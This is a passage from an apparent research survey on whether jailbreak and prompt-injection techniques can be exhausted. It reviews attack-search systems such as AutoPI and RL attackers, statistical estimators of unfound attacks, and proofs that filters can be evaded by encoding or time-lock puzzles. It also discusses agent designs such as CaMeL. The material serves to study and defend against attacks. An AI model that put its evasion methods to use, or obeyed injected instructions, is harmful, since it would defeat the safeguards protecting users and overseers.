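These are large improvements, but the adaptive attackers still succeeded in up to 10% of scenarios. That was four of 40, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%. He and colleagues chose scenarios in which static attacks had already broken an undefended Qwen3-4B, which made the test harder for the defence than a random sample would have been. But a small, four-billion-parameter model wrote the attacks, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. Nasr and colleagues had broken other defences by tailoring their methods to each one, and a similar effort here would probably have raised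 the success rate.

He and colleagues also stopped after one round and did not train a new attacker against the hardened models, partly because it might succeed too rarely to learn anything. Failure to train one would therefore be poor evidence that no techniques were left.

### Jailbreaks built from familiar parts

PIPETTE's measure comes from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), a study of harmful-content jailbreaks that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The study makes the best case that the supply of techniques is limited. Dabas and colleagues extracted 16,901 descriptions of techniques, which they call skills, from jailbreaks in 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. They then compressed the descriptions into a dictionary of about 397 skills.

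Dabas and colleagues then tested whether old techniques could account for new ones. They built the dictionary from attacks that predated 15 August 2024 and tested it on later attacks. On average, the program could rebuild a technique from a later attack using five to seven dictionary entries. As they added more old attacks, the dictionary's rating on later ones rose and then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5. They interpret this as diminishing novelty, with most new jailbreaks combining old parts in new ways.

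The finding is useful for defence. Dabas and colleagues trained two open models on mixtures of techniques from the dictionary, and the models became more resistant to jailbreaks they had not seen. Covering more techniques helped even when the amount of training data stayed the same, as Damianakis and Psounis note. This is cleaner evidence for the value of variety than PIPETTE's comparison, in which the size of the collections also changed.

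The dictionary's average rating of about 4.3 is weaker evidence that jailbreaks will run out. Language models wrote the descriptions and rated the matches, and broad descriptions can hide new techniques, just as broad categories can. The program can also combine several entries to explain a single new technique, which makes a good match easier to find. Researchers could check for this by having people invent techniques deliberately unlike the old ones, then rating how well the dictionary explained them. If these also got about 4.3, the rating would be a poor measure of whether an attack was new.

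He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has compared the ratings from PIPETTE's grader with human judgements. That matters because trivia questions misled GPT-4o-mini in Wen and colleagues' experiment, although PIPETTE's grader has the advantage of receiving explanations of how each attack works.

The test also covered only about three months of later attacks, because the cut-off was in mid-August and the collection ends in November. Researchers who publish a few months apart read the same papers and attack similar models, so their techniques are likely to overlap. New kinds of model can also make new techniques possible. For example, attacks that imitate a model's private reasoning make sense only against models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

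Even if the 397 entries were complete, the number of combinations would be enormous. There are

397! / (5! × 392!) ≈ 80 billion

ways to choose five of them, and about 290 trillion ways to choose seven. Most of these would make no sense or would not work, and a model that had learned to resist each part might resist most of the mixtures too. But Dabas and colleagues found that training on single techniques did not prepare a model well for attacks that combined many of them. A complete list of parts is therefore not a complete list of attacks.

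### Two readings of a levelling curve

Dabas and colleagues' curve and RL-Hammer's curve both rise at first and then flatten as more attacks add little that is new. The flattening can mean that the search has covered nearly everything there is to find or that it is stuck finding the same kinds of attack, and the shape of the curve alone can't show which.

RL-Hammer's searcher got stuck. Its score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20, but PIPETTE's attacker reached 0.60 against the same model on the same training scenarios. Statistical estimates of how many techniques remain unseen are also distorted if they rely only on a stuck searcher's record.

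It is harder to say which reading fits *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. Its attacks came from many research groups using different methods, so the curve is less likely to reflect one searcher's habits. But the groups were not independent, and all were looking for attacks good enough to publish. The rating also levelled off below the maximum of 5, either because the grader was strict or because later attacks kept introducing something the older ones couldn't explain.

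Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that working injections lie in separate regions, one for each technique, with gaps between them that small edits rarely cross. An attacker that improves an attack by rewording it would then explore one region thoroughly and miss the others. This fits what happened when they tested AutoPI, their own attack-search system.

AutoPI works through a published list of 34 techniques, divided into 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, a language model writes one injection for every sub-technique. If none of them works, it rewrites each one up to three times, using a judge's comments on why it failed. Damianakis and Psounis compared this sweep with a version of AutoPI that starts from a strong injection written by people and keeps refining it. Both versions attacked the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B in about 950 AgentDojo scenarios, with a limit of 529 attempts in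 each:

| Version of AutoPI | Scenarios broken | Techniques by attempt 100 | Techniques by attempt 529 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refines one strong injection | 67.0% | 20 | 20 |
| Works through the list | 42.9% | 24 | 31 |

The refining version found all of its techniques in the first 100 attempts, even though plenty of others worked on the same model. It was also the better attacker by the usual measure. The sweep kept finding new techniques for longer, partly because it tries some of them late. But the order doesn't explain all of the later finds. After trying every sub-technique once, AutoPI had succeeded with 26 techniques, and rewriting its failed attempts brought the total to 31, so a technique that seems not to work may just need a better example.

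Other attackers showed the same trade-off between success and variety. *Climbing the Hill*, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust models, succeeded in 87% of the scenarios but used only 21 techniques. More than 99% of its successful attacks claimed some kind of authority. AutoPI's lead in variety depends partly on how many successful attacks each attacker produced. When Damianakis and Psounis compared equal samples of 98 successful attacks, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques, the best rival, PIMiner, averaged 20.4, and *Climbing the Hill* averaged 16.5.

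AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because Damianakis and Psounis built it around the same list that they used for scoring. To reduce the bias, they had Claude Opus 5.5 label every attacker's successes three times without being told which attacker produced them, and usually required two labels to agree. They also checked a small sample of the labels against human judgements and found them fairly accurate. A separate comparison used embeddings instead of the list. In that comparison, PIMiner was at least as varied as AutoPI over all scenarios, but AutoPI was more varied in the scenarios that the original human-written injection had failed to break.

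Google DeepMind already rewards its Gemini 4 red-teaming system for finding new techniques, not just new wordings, according to Damianakis and Psounis, but it hasn't published its list of techniques or how many the system finds. OpenAI encourages variety in GPT-Red by training it against many defenders. A shared list would let outsiders compare such systems. But Damianakis and Psounis have not yet trained a model on AutoPI's attacks, so it is still unknown whether covering more of their list leads to a better defence.

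A published list also limits how many techniques can be found. AutoPI failed with three of the 34 techniques, but at least one rival attacker succeeded with each of those three, so together the attackers made every technique work against Qwen3.6-35B. A curve of techniques found would have to level off at 34, simply because the list contains no more.

Against a robust model, too few attacks may succeed to draw a useful curve. AutoPI broke Claude Haiku 5.5 in only 6 of 97 scenarios, using nine techniques. The other 25 techniques may no longer work on that model, or AutoPI's examples of them may not have been good enough.

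AutoPI also tried only one sub-technique at a time, so it would leave combinations untested even if every technique on the list succeeded.

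## Estimating how many attacks remain unfound

Naturalists have long had to estimate how many species they have missed. In the early 1940s Alexander Corbet came home from two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip would produce. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes Corbet's question from the questions of whether the next butterfly will be a new species and how many species exist. A developer deciding whether to pay for another month of red-teaming needs an answer to Corbet's question, a forecast of what that month will find. To claim that every jailbreak has been found, the developer would need to estimate the total number, which is much harder.

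*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the ecologists' methods to fuzzing, in which a program tests other software by feeding it a stream of generated inputs. It treats each input as a specimen and the behaviour that input triggers as its species. Böhme hypothesised that the rare behaviours a fuzzer has already triggered indicate how many behaviours it has missed. He ran a popular fuzzer on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months, and the estimates were reasonably accurate.

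No published study appears to apply these estimators to jailbreaks, so a worked example has to use invented numbers. In the closest related work, Hirashima's VSAT (2026) estimates how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) estimates how often a deployed machine-learning system will meet conditions that its data barely covered.

### The chance that the next success is new

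Suppose an attacker has made 1,000 successful attacks on a model, and reviewers have sorted them into 60 techniques. Twelve techniques appear only once and six appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will use a new technique is the number of techniques seen once (the singletons) divided by the number of successes:

12 / 1,000 = 1.2%.

*Next-token functional estimation* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2026) explains the reasoning. Twelve of the 1,000 successes use a technique that appears in none of the other 999, so any of the 12 would have looked new if it had come last. The argument assumes that successes are independent draws from a fixed mix of techniques.

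A standard approximation for the error is √(12 + 2×6)/1,000, or about 0.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 2.2%. The estimate is less reliable for small samples. For example, twenty successes that happened to include no singletons would give an estimate of zero. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which uses the estimate to decide when a program that groups data should stop searching, warns that a stopping rule based on the estimate alone may end the search too early.

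The 1.2% is also a share of successful attempts, so if only 5% of attempts succeed, a new technique turns up about once in 1,700 attempts. The figure applies only to GPT-Red, because it weights each technique by how often GPT-Red succeeds with it. A criminal could favour a technique that GPT-Red almost never tries.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) use the same ratio in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* to describe the risk to a product's users. They treat each beta tester's report as a random draw from the user population, and each defect as a species. If 12 of 1,000 reports describe defects that nobody else reported, they put the chance that a new user meets an undiscovered defect at no more than 1.2%. The ratio tends to be too high because all defects reported only once are counted as signs of unknown defects, even though some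 are fairly common and happened to come up once.

But the ratio is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects, the ratio was at least as high as the true risk in 53% of samples with 25 reports and 89% of samples with 100. A developer who wanted to be confident about one product would need to add a margin to the ratio.

The bound also requires independent reports of real encounters, including repeats. In a deduplicated list, every defect is a singleton and the ratio is 100%. The bound applies only to the current version of the software. If 30% of users hit a defect that stops them from going further, they will reach code that no tester has run once the developer fixes it, so the developer has to collect new reports.

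Even a perfect version of this bound would reveal little about attackers, because beta testers find failures by accident, while attackers search for them and share what they find. After reading a forum, an attacker may start with a technique that no ordinary user would try in ten thousand sessions.

### Estimating the total

Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the total number of species from those seen once and twice:

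60 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 72.

To see where this comes from, suppose that every rare technique turns up λ times on average in 1,000 successes. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the number of techniques seen twice should be λ/2 times the number seen once, and the number seen once should be λ times the number never seen. Here 12 techniques were seen once and 6 were seen twice, so λ is 1 and the number never seen should also be 12. This agrees with the Good–Turing estimate, since 12 techniques that each account for 0.1% of successes add up to 1.2%.

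If some of the missing techniques are rarer than others, there must be more than 12 of them to produce the same counts. Statisticians therefore treat Chao1 as a lower bound, and the sensible reading is "at least 72, give or take sampling error". The data put no useful upper limit on the total, because 12,000 missing techniques that each account for one success in a million would also make up 1.2% of successes.

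Forecasts of what further searching will find are reliable only over short distances. The Good–Toulmin estimator, which Eriksson recommends for these, takes r, the size of the new sample relative to the old one, and adds up

(number seen once)·r − (number seen twice)·r² + (number seen three times)·r³ − …

For another 100 successes, r is 0.1 and the forecast is 1.2 − 0.06, or about 1.1 new techniques. For another 10,000, r is 10, and the sum starts 120 − 600, with even larger swings in later terms. Better estimators exist, but Eriksson cites a proof that without assumptions about the rarest species, the largest r that any reliable forecast can cover grows only with the logarithm of the original sample's size. Going from 1,000 successes to a million would roughly double that r, so the developer could forecast many more successes ahead, but only about twice as many in proportion to the sample.

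One common assumption is that the frequencies of rare species follow a power law. Eriksson's forecast is then

S·[(1 + r)^α − 1],

where S is the number of species found so far and α is the share of them seen once. In the example, α is 12/60, or 0.2. After a million successes the attacker would have found about 179 more techniques, for a total of 239, and the number would keep growing for as long as the search did. The same 1,000 attacks are therefore compatible with a total in the low seventies and with a supply that never ends.

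Both Good–Turing and Chao1 depend heavily on the number of singletons, so their estimates are sensitive to mistakes by the people or models that sort the attacks. If six of the 12 singletons were copies of common techniques that a reviewer failed to recognise, there would be only 54 techniques, with six seen once and six seen twice. The estimated chance that the next attack uses a new technique would halve to 0.6%, and Chao1 would give a total of 57. Correcting six labels in 1,000 would therefore cut the estimated number of missing techniques from 12 to 3. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) proposes a correction for samples with many singletons, which moves the estimate towards the middle of the possible range. This makes the estimate less erratic, but a value near the middle reflects a lack of information about the true number.

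### Comparing what two teams found

Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists catch some animals, mark them, release them, and then count the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose one red team finds 50 techniques that work on a model, another finds 40, and 25 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's techniques. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 40 are half of everything, and the total is

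50 × 40 / 25 = 80.

Together the teams found 65 techniques, so 15 remain. (A correction for small samples, due to Douglas Chapman, changes the total only to 79.)

Now suppose the teams use similar attackers and the overlap is 35. The estimated total falls to 57. The teams found 55 techniques between them, so only 2 seem to be left to find.

The estimate of 57 could be badly wrong. Suppose there are really 80 techniques, but neither team's attacker would ever try 23 of them, perhaps because both started from chat models trained on much the same text. If the teams search independently among the other 57, they should have about 50 × 40 / 57 = 35 techniques in common. The estimate would then be correct for what attackers of this kind can find, but nothing in the data would show that the other 23 exist. More searching by the same two teams would only make the estimate look more certain.

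Dependence can also push the estimate up. If the teams divided the work between them, they might share only 10 techniques, which would give a total of 200. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If reviewers missed five of the 25 matches, the overlap would be 20, the total 100, and the number left 30 instead of 15. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in ecology, where errors in reading animals' DNA create "ghost" individuals that are never caught again.

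Software engineers have used capture–recapture since 1992 to estimate how many defects a group of inspectors has missed, but they seldom know the true number, so they can't easily tell when the method has failed. Theodoro (2026) tested the method in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* by replaying recorded sessions of AI agents while repeatedly interrupting the software that collected their logs. Theodoro then estimated how many actions the logs had missed, and could check the estimate against a separate ledger that held the real count.

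When Theodoro compared the logs with a record of the changes the agents left behind, the 95% interval contained the real count in 269 of 277 runs. (Technical faults ruled out another 23 runs.) When the comparison used only two logs with the same interruptions, the interval contained the real count in 10 of the 277 runs.

A much smaller dependence can do similar damage. In earlier simulations, Theodoro made the logs omit actions that the record of changes could not show a fifth more often than other actions. The share of intervals containing the true value fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals were barely wider, so an auditor without the ledger would not have noticed the problem.

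Searches for flaws in code suggest that different language models tend to find the same ones. In one project in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), every model configuration found the same four flaws in all 25 runs. The models and a conventional scanner missed different flaws, but Snyk sells the scanner and used its findings as the reference list. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, writes that relying on a single model limits coverage because the model tends to examine code in the same way each time. Nobody has measured how far this holds for jailbreaks, but attackers that share a base model, a training recipe and a library of known attacks probably find many of the same ones. A developer would learn more from comparing a language-model attacker with a gradient search or a group of people than from comparing two similar language-model attackers.

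The two teams also have to search the same system. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury, 2020) describes a version of the method for security, in which a company doesn't fix the flaws one team finds and waits to see whether another team finds them too. This works for code that isn't changing. A language model's developer would have to keep a frozen copy for the second team, because patching the model between searches would remove the overlap the method needs.

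### When every attack fails

If a tester makes n independent attempts and all of them fail, the highest success rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/n, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all 520 could still fail on up to 0.57% of such requests, or one in 174.

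A test of 520 requests is useful for common failures but not for rare ones. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would get through all 520 without a failure 59% of the time. To reduce that chance to 5%, the tester would need about 3,000 requests, or about 300,000 if the model fails once in 100,000.

The attempts also have to be independent, and test sets often contain many versions of the same prompt. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides n by

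1 + (m − 1)·ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 requests are then worth about 153, and the bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets out the methodology of such a ranking, corrects for jailbreaks that share components. Take 100 jailbreaks of equal weight, in which any two have a fifth of their combined components in common. Its formula counts them as

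100² / (100 + 100 × 99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8

distinct jailbreaks. A thousand of them would count as 4.98. However many a program generates by shuffling the same parts, the number never exceeds five. This makes a large count of failed prompts much less reassuring if the prompts came from one generator.

For adaptive attacks, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, basing each on the reply to the last. If five independent campaigns all fail, the next could still have up to a 45% chance of success.

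A campaign by expert testers can be much more informative than a single prompt. Suppose a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable increase ninefold. Kaur calculates that about 4,400 fixed prompts, all refused, would provide as much evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 requests instead of once in 1,000. But if a campaign would break both kinds of model 90% of the time, its failure provides no evidence about which kind is being tested. The tester therefore has to know how often the campaign works on a model with a known weakness. Kaur says that developers often build such models but almost never report how often the campaign works on them.

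These bounds don't cover attacks unlike those tested. A model that refuses every AdvBench request in English could still comply with all of them in an untested language.

### Forecasting rare failures

A tester can learn more from failed attacks by measuring how close each one came to working. Best-of-N jailbreaking repeatedly makes random changes to a request's characters, and Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that the share of requests it breaks grows predictably with the number of attempts. That forecast covers requests already in the test, while *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts what will happen with requests that nobody has sent yet.

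Most queries that a model refuses have some small chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that chance for each query in a small test and look at the highest values. They found that these follow a regular pattern as the number of queries grows:

−log Q(n) ≈ c·n^(−b),

where Q(n) is the level that only one query in n exceeds, and b and c are constants. The method fits them to the ten most dangerous queries in the test.

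Suppose one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of working, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. As powers of ten, these chances have exponents of −6 and −4, so ten times as many queries multiply the exponent by two thirds. If that pattern continues, the next two exponents are −2.67 and −1.78. The most effective of 10,000 queries should then work about 0.2% of the time, and the most effective of 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. A test that sent each of 1,000 queries once would very probably have found nothing.

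Jones and colleagues tried this on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the average query. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

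A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but such a forecast is still much better than none. The overall risk from a product can be high even when each query has only a small chance of causing harm, because those chances add up over millions of queries.

Later work has looked at how to use a limited number of trials. A prompt that causes a failure 1% of the time will cause none in ten trials about 90% of the time, so a quick test misses most such prompts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tests every prompt a few times, predicts which of the apparently safe ones are most likely to cause a failure, and runs the remaining trials on those. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses survival curves from medicine to show the chance that a tester has found a first jailbreak after a given number of strategies. The curves can distinguish a model that usually breaks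 on the second strategy from one that usually breaks on the ninth, even if both break by the tenth and so have the same final success rate.

All of these forecasts assume that future attacks will resemble the ones already tested. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, and they say that real attackers may adapt. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) test an attacker that does adapt, by updating its weights during the attack. With 120 samples, it succeeded 72.4% of the time, compared with 55.9% for Best-of-N. A developer who had extrapolated from Best-of-N's results would have underestimated this attacker.

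### Attackers who learn

An attacker that learns will repeat a technique that works, so its successes come in runs, which can make the Good–Turing estimate far too low. Suppose 1,000 successes consist of 100 runs of ten, each using a single technique. Of the 60 techniques used, 40 appear in one run and 20 appear in three. Every technique has been seen at least ten times, so there are no singletons, and the estimated chance of finding a new technique is zero. Counting by runs gives 40 singletons in 100, so there is about a 40% chance that the next run will use a new technique.

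A bigger sample doesn't solve this. When Nakul and colleagues simulated a process that tends to stay in the same state, the error of the Good–Turing estimate stayed about the same as they added data. Their remedy is to leave out each observation's neighbours as well as the observation itself, which works if the dependence fades quickly enough. Eriksson deals with a related problem, that butterflies of one species tend to turn up together, by counting each day of a collecting trip as one observation. It is safer to assume that days are independent than that individual butterflies are. The equivalent for red-teaming would be to train an attacker from scratch many times and record the set of techniques that each run finds. Wen and colleagues' attackers, which settled on one pattern per training run, would then provide one observation each instead of thousands. The estimate would be more reliable,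 but a large sample would take a lot of compute.

Leaving out neighbours also assumes that the mix of techniques stays the same over time, but an attacker that learns is designed to change its mix. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the variety of one attacker's output was 98% of its starting level after nine updates and 64% after 24. An estimate from the early attacks would not describe the later attacker. The model under attack also changes whenever its developer repairs it.

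Böhme's results are a reason not to abandon the estimators entirely. The fuzzer in those experiments also used feedback to choose its next inputs, and the resulting bias shrank as the fuzzer ran longer. But that fuzzer keeps inputs because they trigger something new, while most trained attackers are rewarded for any success. The closest evidence on language models is less encouraging, because the version of AutoPI that refined one strong injection found no new techniques after its first 100 attempts per scenario, even though other techniques worked on the same model.

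The count also depends on what reviewers call a technique. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) analyses 563,349 attack records from an online game in which players try to talk their way past each other's prompt defences. The records contain 271,378 distinct texts, not counting differences in spacing and capital letters, and the study groups these into 121,226 families of variants. Damianakis and Psounis's scheme would sort attacks like these into at most 34 techniques or six classes. If reviewers counted only the six classes, a sample of any size would soon have no singletons, and every estimator would indicate that the search was complete. They would keep finding new attacks if they counted distinct texts, as long as people kept writing them.

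Researchers could at least test the estimators where the number of working attacks is known. On Qwen3.6-35B, for example, all 34 techniques on that list work. Applying Good–Turing, Chao1 and capture–recapture to each attacker's record would show how far the estimates fall short of 34, and whether two attackers of different kinds give a closer estimate than two of the same kind.

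## What would show that the attacks had run out

Finding an attack proves that attacks remain, but no record of past attacks can rule out a technique that every attacker has missed. Anyone who claims that the attacks have run out therefore needs a test that could have proved them wrong. Several computer scientists have argued that the claim can't be true of either ordinary software or language models.

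### Whether the flaws in a program can run out

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that undiscovered software flaws are "essentially unlimited in practice". The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. Spring imagines a function that labels every state a program can reach as secure or insecure, where a state is the complete contents of the program's memory at one moment. The function would have to determine whether the list of states ever ends, which would solve the halting problem, so no such function can exist.

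Real computers have limited memory, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them. Spring replies that the limit makes no practical difference. The number of possible states for a program with 3.5 gigabytes of memory has more than eight billion digits. If a checking tool could reduce every kilobyte to a single statement, the number of combinations would still have about a million digits. Cryptographers consider 10⁷⁷ possibilities too many to search.

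This shows that no general method can list every flaw in every program, but not that any particular program has another flaw. A program with a huge number of states may also have few flaws, because a single flaw can cover an enormous number of states. Spring accepts that programmers can prove particular properties of particular programs, and recommends restricted programming languages that make this easier.

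The halting problem also doesn't apply directly to a language model with fixed limits on its input and output, because such a model always stops. A tester could in principle try every input, but there are too many to do this in practice. An agent that runs code and keeps reading from the internet is closer to the programs Spring has in mind.

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, wrote a 622-line program with an endless supply of flaws. It starts with 11, and each run adds a module containing five more, so after k runs there are 11 + 5k. The modules differ in details such as the size of a block of memory, but the rules for numbering public vulnerabilities treat each one as a separate component, so its flaws count as new. If we counted types of weakness instead, the total would stay at 11. Whether jailbreaks can run out similarly depends on whether we count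 wordings or techniques.

### Formal limits on models and filters

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that making bad behaviour rare isn't enough to prevent it. They describe a model as a mixture of two sources of text,

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. Each sentence typical of P₋ makes it more likely that the text comes from P₋, so the model gives that source more weight when it continues. Some prompt of

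(1/β)·(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences will therefore make the model behave almost as badly as P₋ does. Here β measures how easily a sentence reveals which source it came from, and ε is how far the result may fall short of P₋'s behaviour.

For some behaviours of Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives an adversarial prompt of one to seven sentences. Training that made the bad source 1,000 times rarer would lengthen the prompt by at most about a sentence and a half.

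The theorem assumes that the model contains a source that behaves badly after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the good source however long the prompt gets. A model that had completely lost the behaviour would have no such source, but whether training can achieve that is an open question. The theorem also doesn't cover services that limit the length of prompts or steer the model's internal activity while it runs. The experiments used opinions and personality traits such as agreeableness, and the guarantee covers only the next sentence. Neither shows whether a model would produce long, accurate instructions for something dangerous.

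Two other results concern filters for harmful content. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider a user who asks the model to encode its answer with a scheme that the filter doesn't know. Any harmless-looking answer could then be a forbidden one in code, so a filter that must never let a forbidden answer through has to block everything. The proof assumes the model is willing and able to do the encoding, which language models often get wrong without tools. It also applies only to filters that can't allow any mistakes, and a filter that accepts some could still block text that looks encoded. Glukhov and colleagues note that a service could restrict the model to a list of pre-approved answers, though this would make it much less useful.

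They also point out that no filter on single answers can stop a user from requesting harmless parts of something harmful in separate conversations and assembling them afterwards. They recommend treating misuse as a security problem and relying partly on access controls and user monitoring.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that run much faster than the model they protect, as most do to save money. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until somebody has done a set amount of computation. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. If such puzzles exist, as cryptographers believe, for some models no fast filter can tell these prompts from innocent ones.

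Ball and colleagues built the model in their proof specifically for that proof, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. Their theorem doesn't cover filters that take as long to run as the model, or filters that read the model's internal activity, as OpenAI's activation classifiers do.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a prompt-injection defense that rewrites prompts before the model receives them can't do all three of these things at once: treat similar prompts similarly, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every output safe. If it does the first two, it must also leave unchanged some prompt on the border between safe and unsafe. But that prompt only just reaches the limit of acceptable harm, and the theorem doesn't cover defenses that can reject prompts.

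*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no model can perfectly prevent prompt injection if it processes instructions and data together without an enforced separation. It compares prompt injection to the buffer overflow, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory reserved for it. Engineers spent decades adding partial defences against overflows, and contained them properly only by using programming languages that rule them out.

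Separation may not be enough either. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email asking for a travel refund and claiming that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act only if the claim is true, but it often can't tell. An agent that ignores every such claim will also ignore the true ones. In the paper's tests, an automated attacker that manipulated this kind of context succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, while static attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. The paper's impossibility argument is informal, and it applies to an agent that has no way of checking, whereas a human assistant with the same problem could phone the head of department.

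### What the proofs leave open

Most of these proofs show that a successful attack exists, but not how much effort it would take to find. Trying every possible key is also certain to break 256-bit encryption, but people trust it because nobody has the computing power to do so. Spring leaves open the equivalent question for software, which is whether defenders can make the next flaw cost an attacker more than it is worth.

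Wolf and colleagues' result offers less reassurance that attacks are hard to produce. The prompts it predicts are short, and the researchers produced working ones for Llama 2 by sampling text from a copy of the model they had trained to behave badly. But the theorem could still hold if only one technique worked on a model, such as filling the prompt with text typical of the bad source. Once a search had found that technique, there might be nothing new left to find, even though the attack still worked.

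So the theorems give good reason to stop hoping for a model that no text can jailbreak. They don't settle whether attackers can run out of new techniques or attacks can become too expensive to be worth attempting.

### Removing a class of attack by design

A developer can also make some attacks harmless without finding them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text can't trigger any consequential action. In the most flexible one, the model writes a program for the user's task before it reads any untrusted material. Debenedetti and colleagues had built such a system, CaMeL, earlier in 2025.

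Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to a manager. The model writes a program that reads the calendar, has a second model with no tools format the entries, and emails the result to the manager's address. An attacker may have hidden instructions in a calendar entry, but the program fixes the recipient and the list of actions before anything reads the entry, so no wording can add a second recipient. The protection covers even techniques that nobody has thought of yet, which a search for attacks could never establish.

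Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that this design can't stop the hidden text from changing what the email says. Such agents also can't take on arbitrary tasks, because many tasks require reading something before deciding what to do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer any reliable guarantees.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes CaMeL as a layer of rules that surrounds an unmodified model and checks each tool use against the origin of the data involved, so a company can add it to a model whose weights it can't change. One weakness is that CaMeL's programs use a subset of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove before a program runs how data will flow through it.

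A guarantee also covers only the boundary that the designers chose to enforce. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked agents whose defences separated instructions from data. Planted instructions worked at most 0.7% of the time. Planted text that contained no instructions but was disguised as trustworthy data, such as a false record of who had written a comment, worked up to 50% of the time. The agent kept doing the user's task, but with information that the attacker controlled.

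None of these designs does much to prevent harmful-content jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and wants an answer instead of an action. The closest equivalent defense would be to restrict the model to approved answers.

### Whether software bugs run out

People have hunted for software bugs in an organised way for decades, so software is a useful test case. The older evidence conflicts. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* followed the OpenBSD operating system through 15 versions and seven and a half years. About 62% of the flaws reported in that time had been present from the start, and there was strong evidence that reports of these original flaws were becoming rarer. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both programs became less vulnerable with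 age, although their programmers were not necessarily writing safer code.

Rescorla, however, concluded in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that the data could not exclude a constant rate of discovery over long periods. *M-STAR* (2018) found no decline in the rate for Debian, a large collection of Linux software, even in programs that had been stable for many years. Counts of discovered flaws are hard to interpret because they depend on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws there are.

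Effort is easier to measure in fuzzing, a form of automated software testing. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which the code a fuzzer had reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time, and others in which the number of bugs found rose in proportion to the code reached. If both patterns hold, each new bug takes longer to find than the last. A fuzzer that had found 10 bugs after 10 hours and 20 after 100 would need 1,000 hours to reach 30 and 10,000 to reach 40, so its progress would seem to have stopped long before it ran out of bugs to find.

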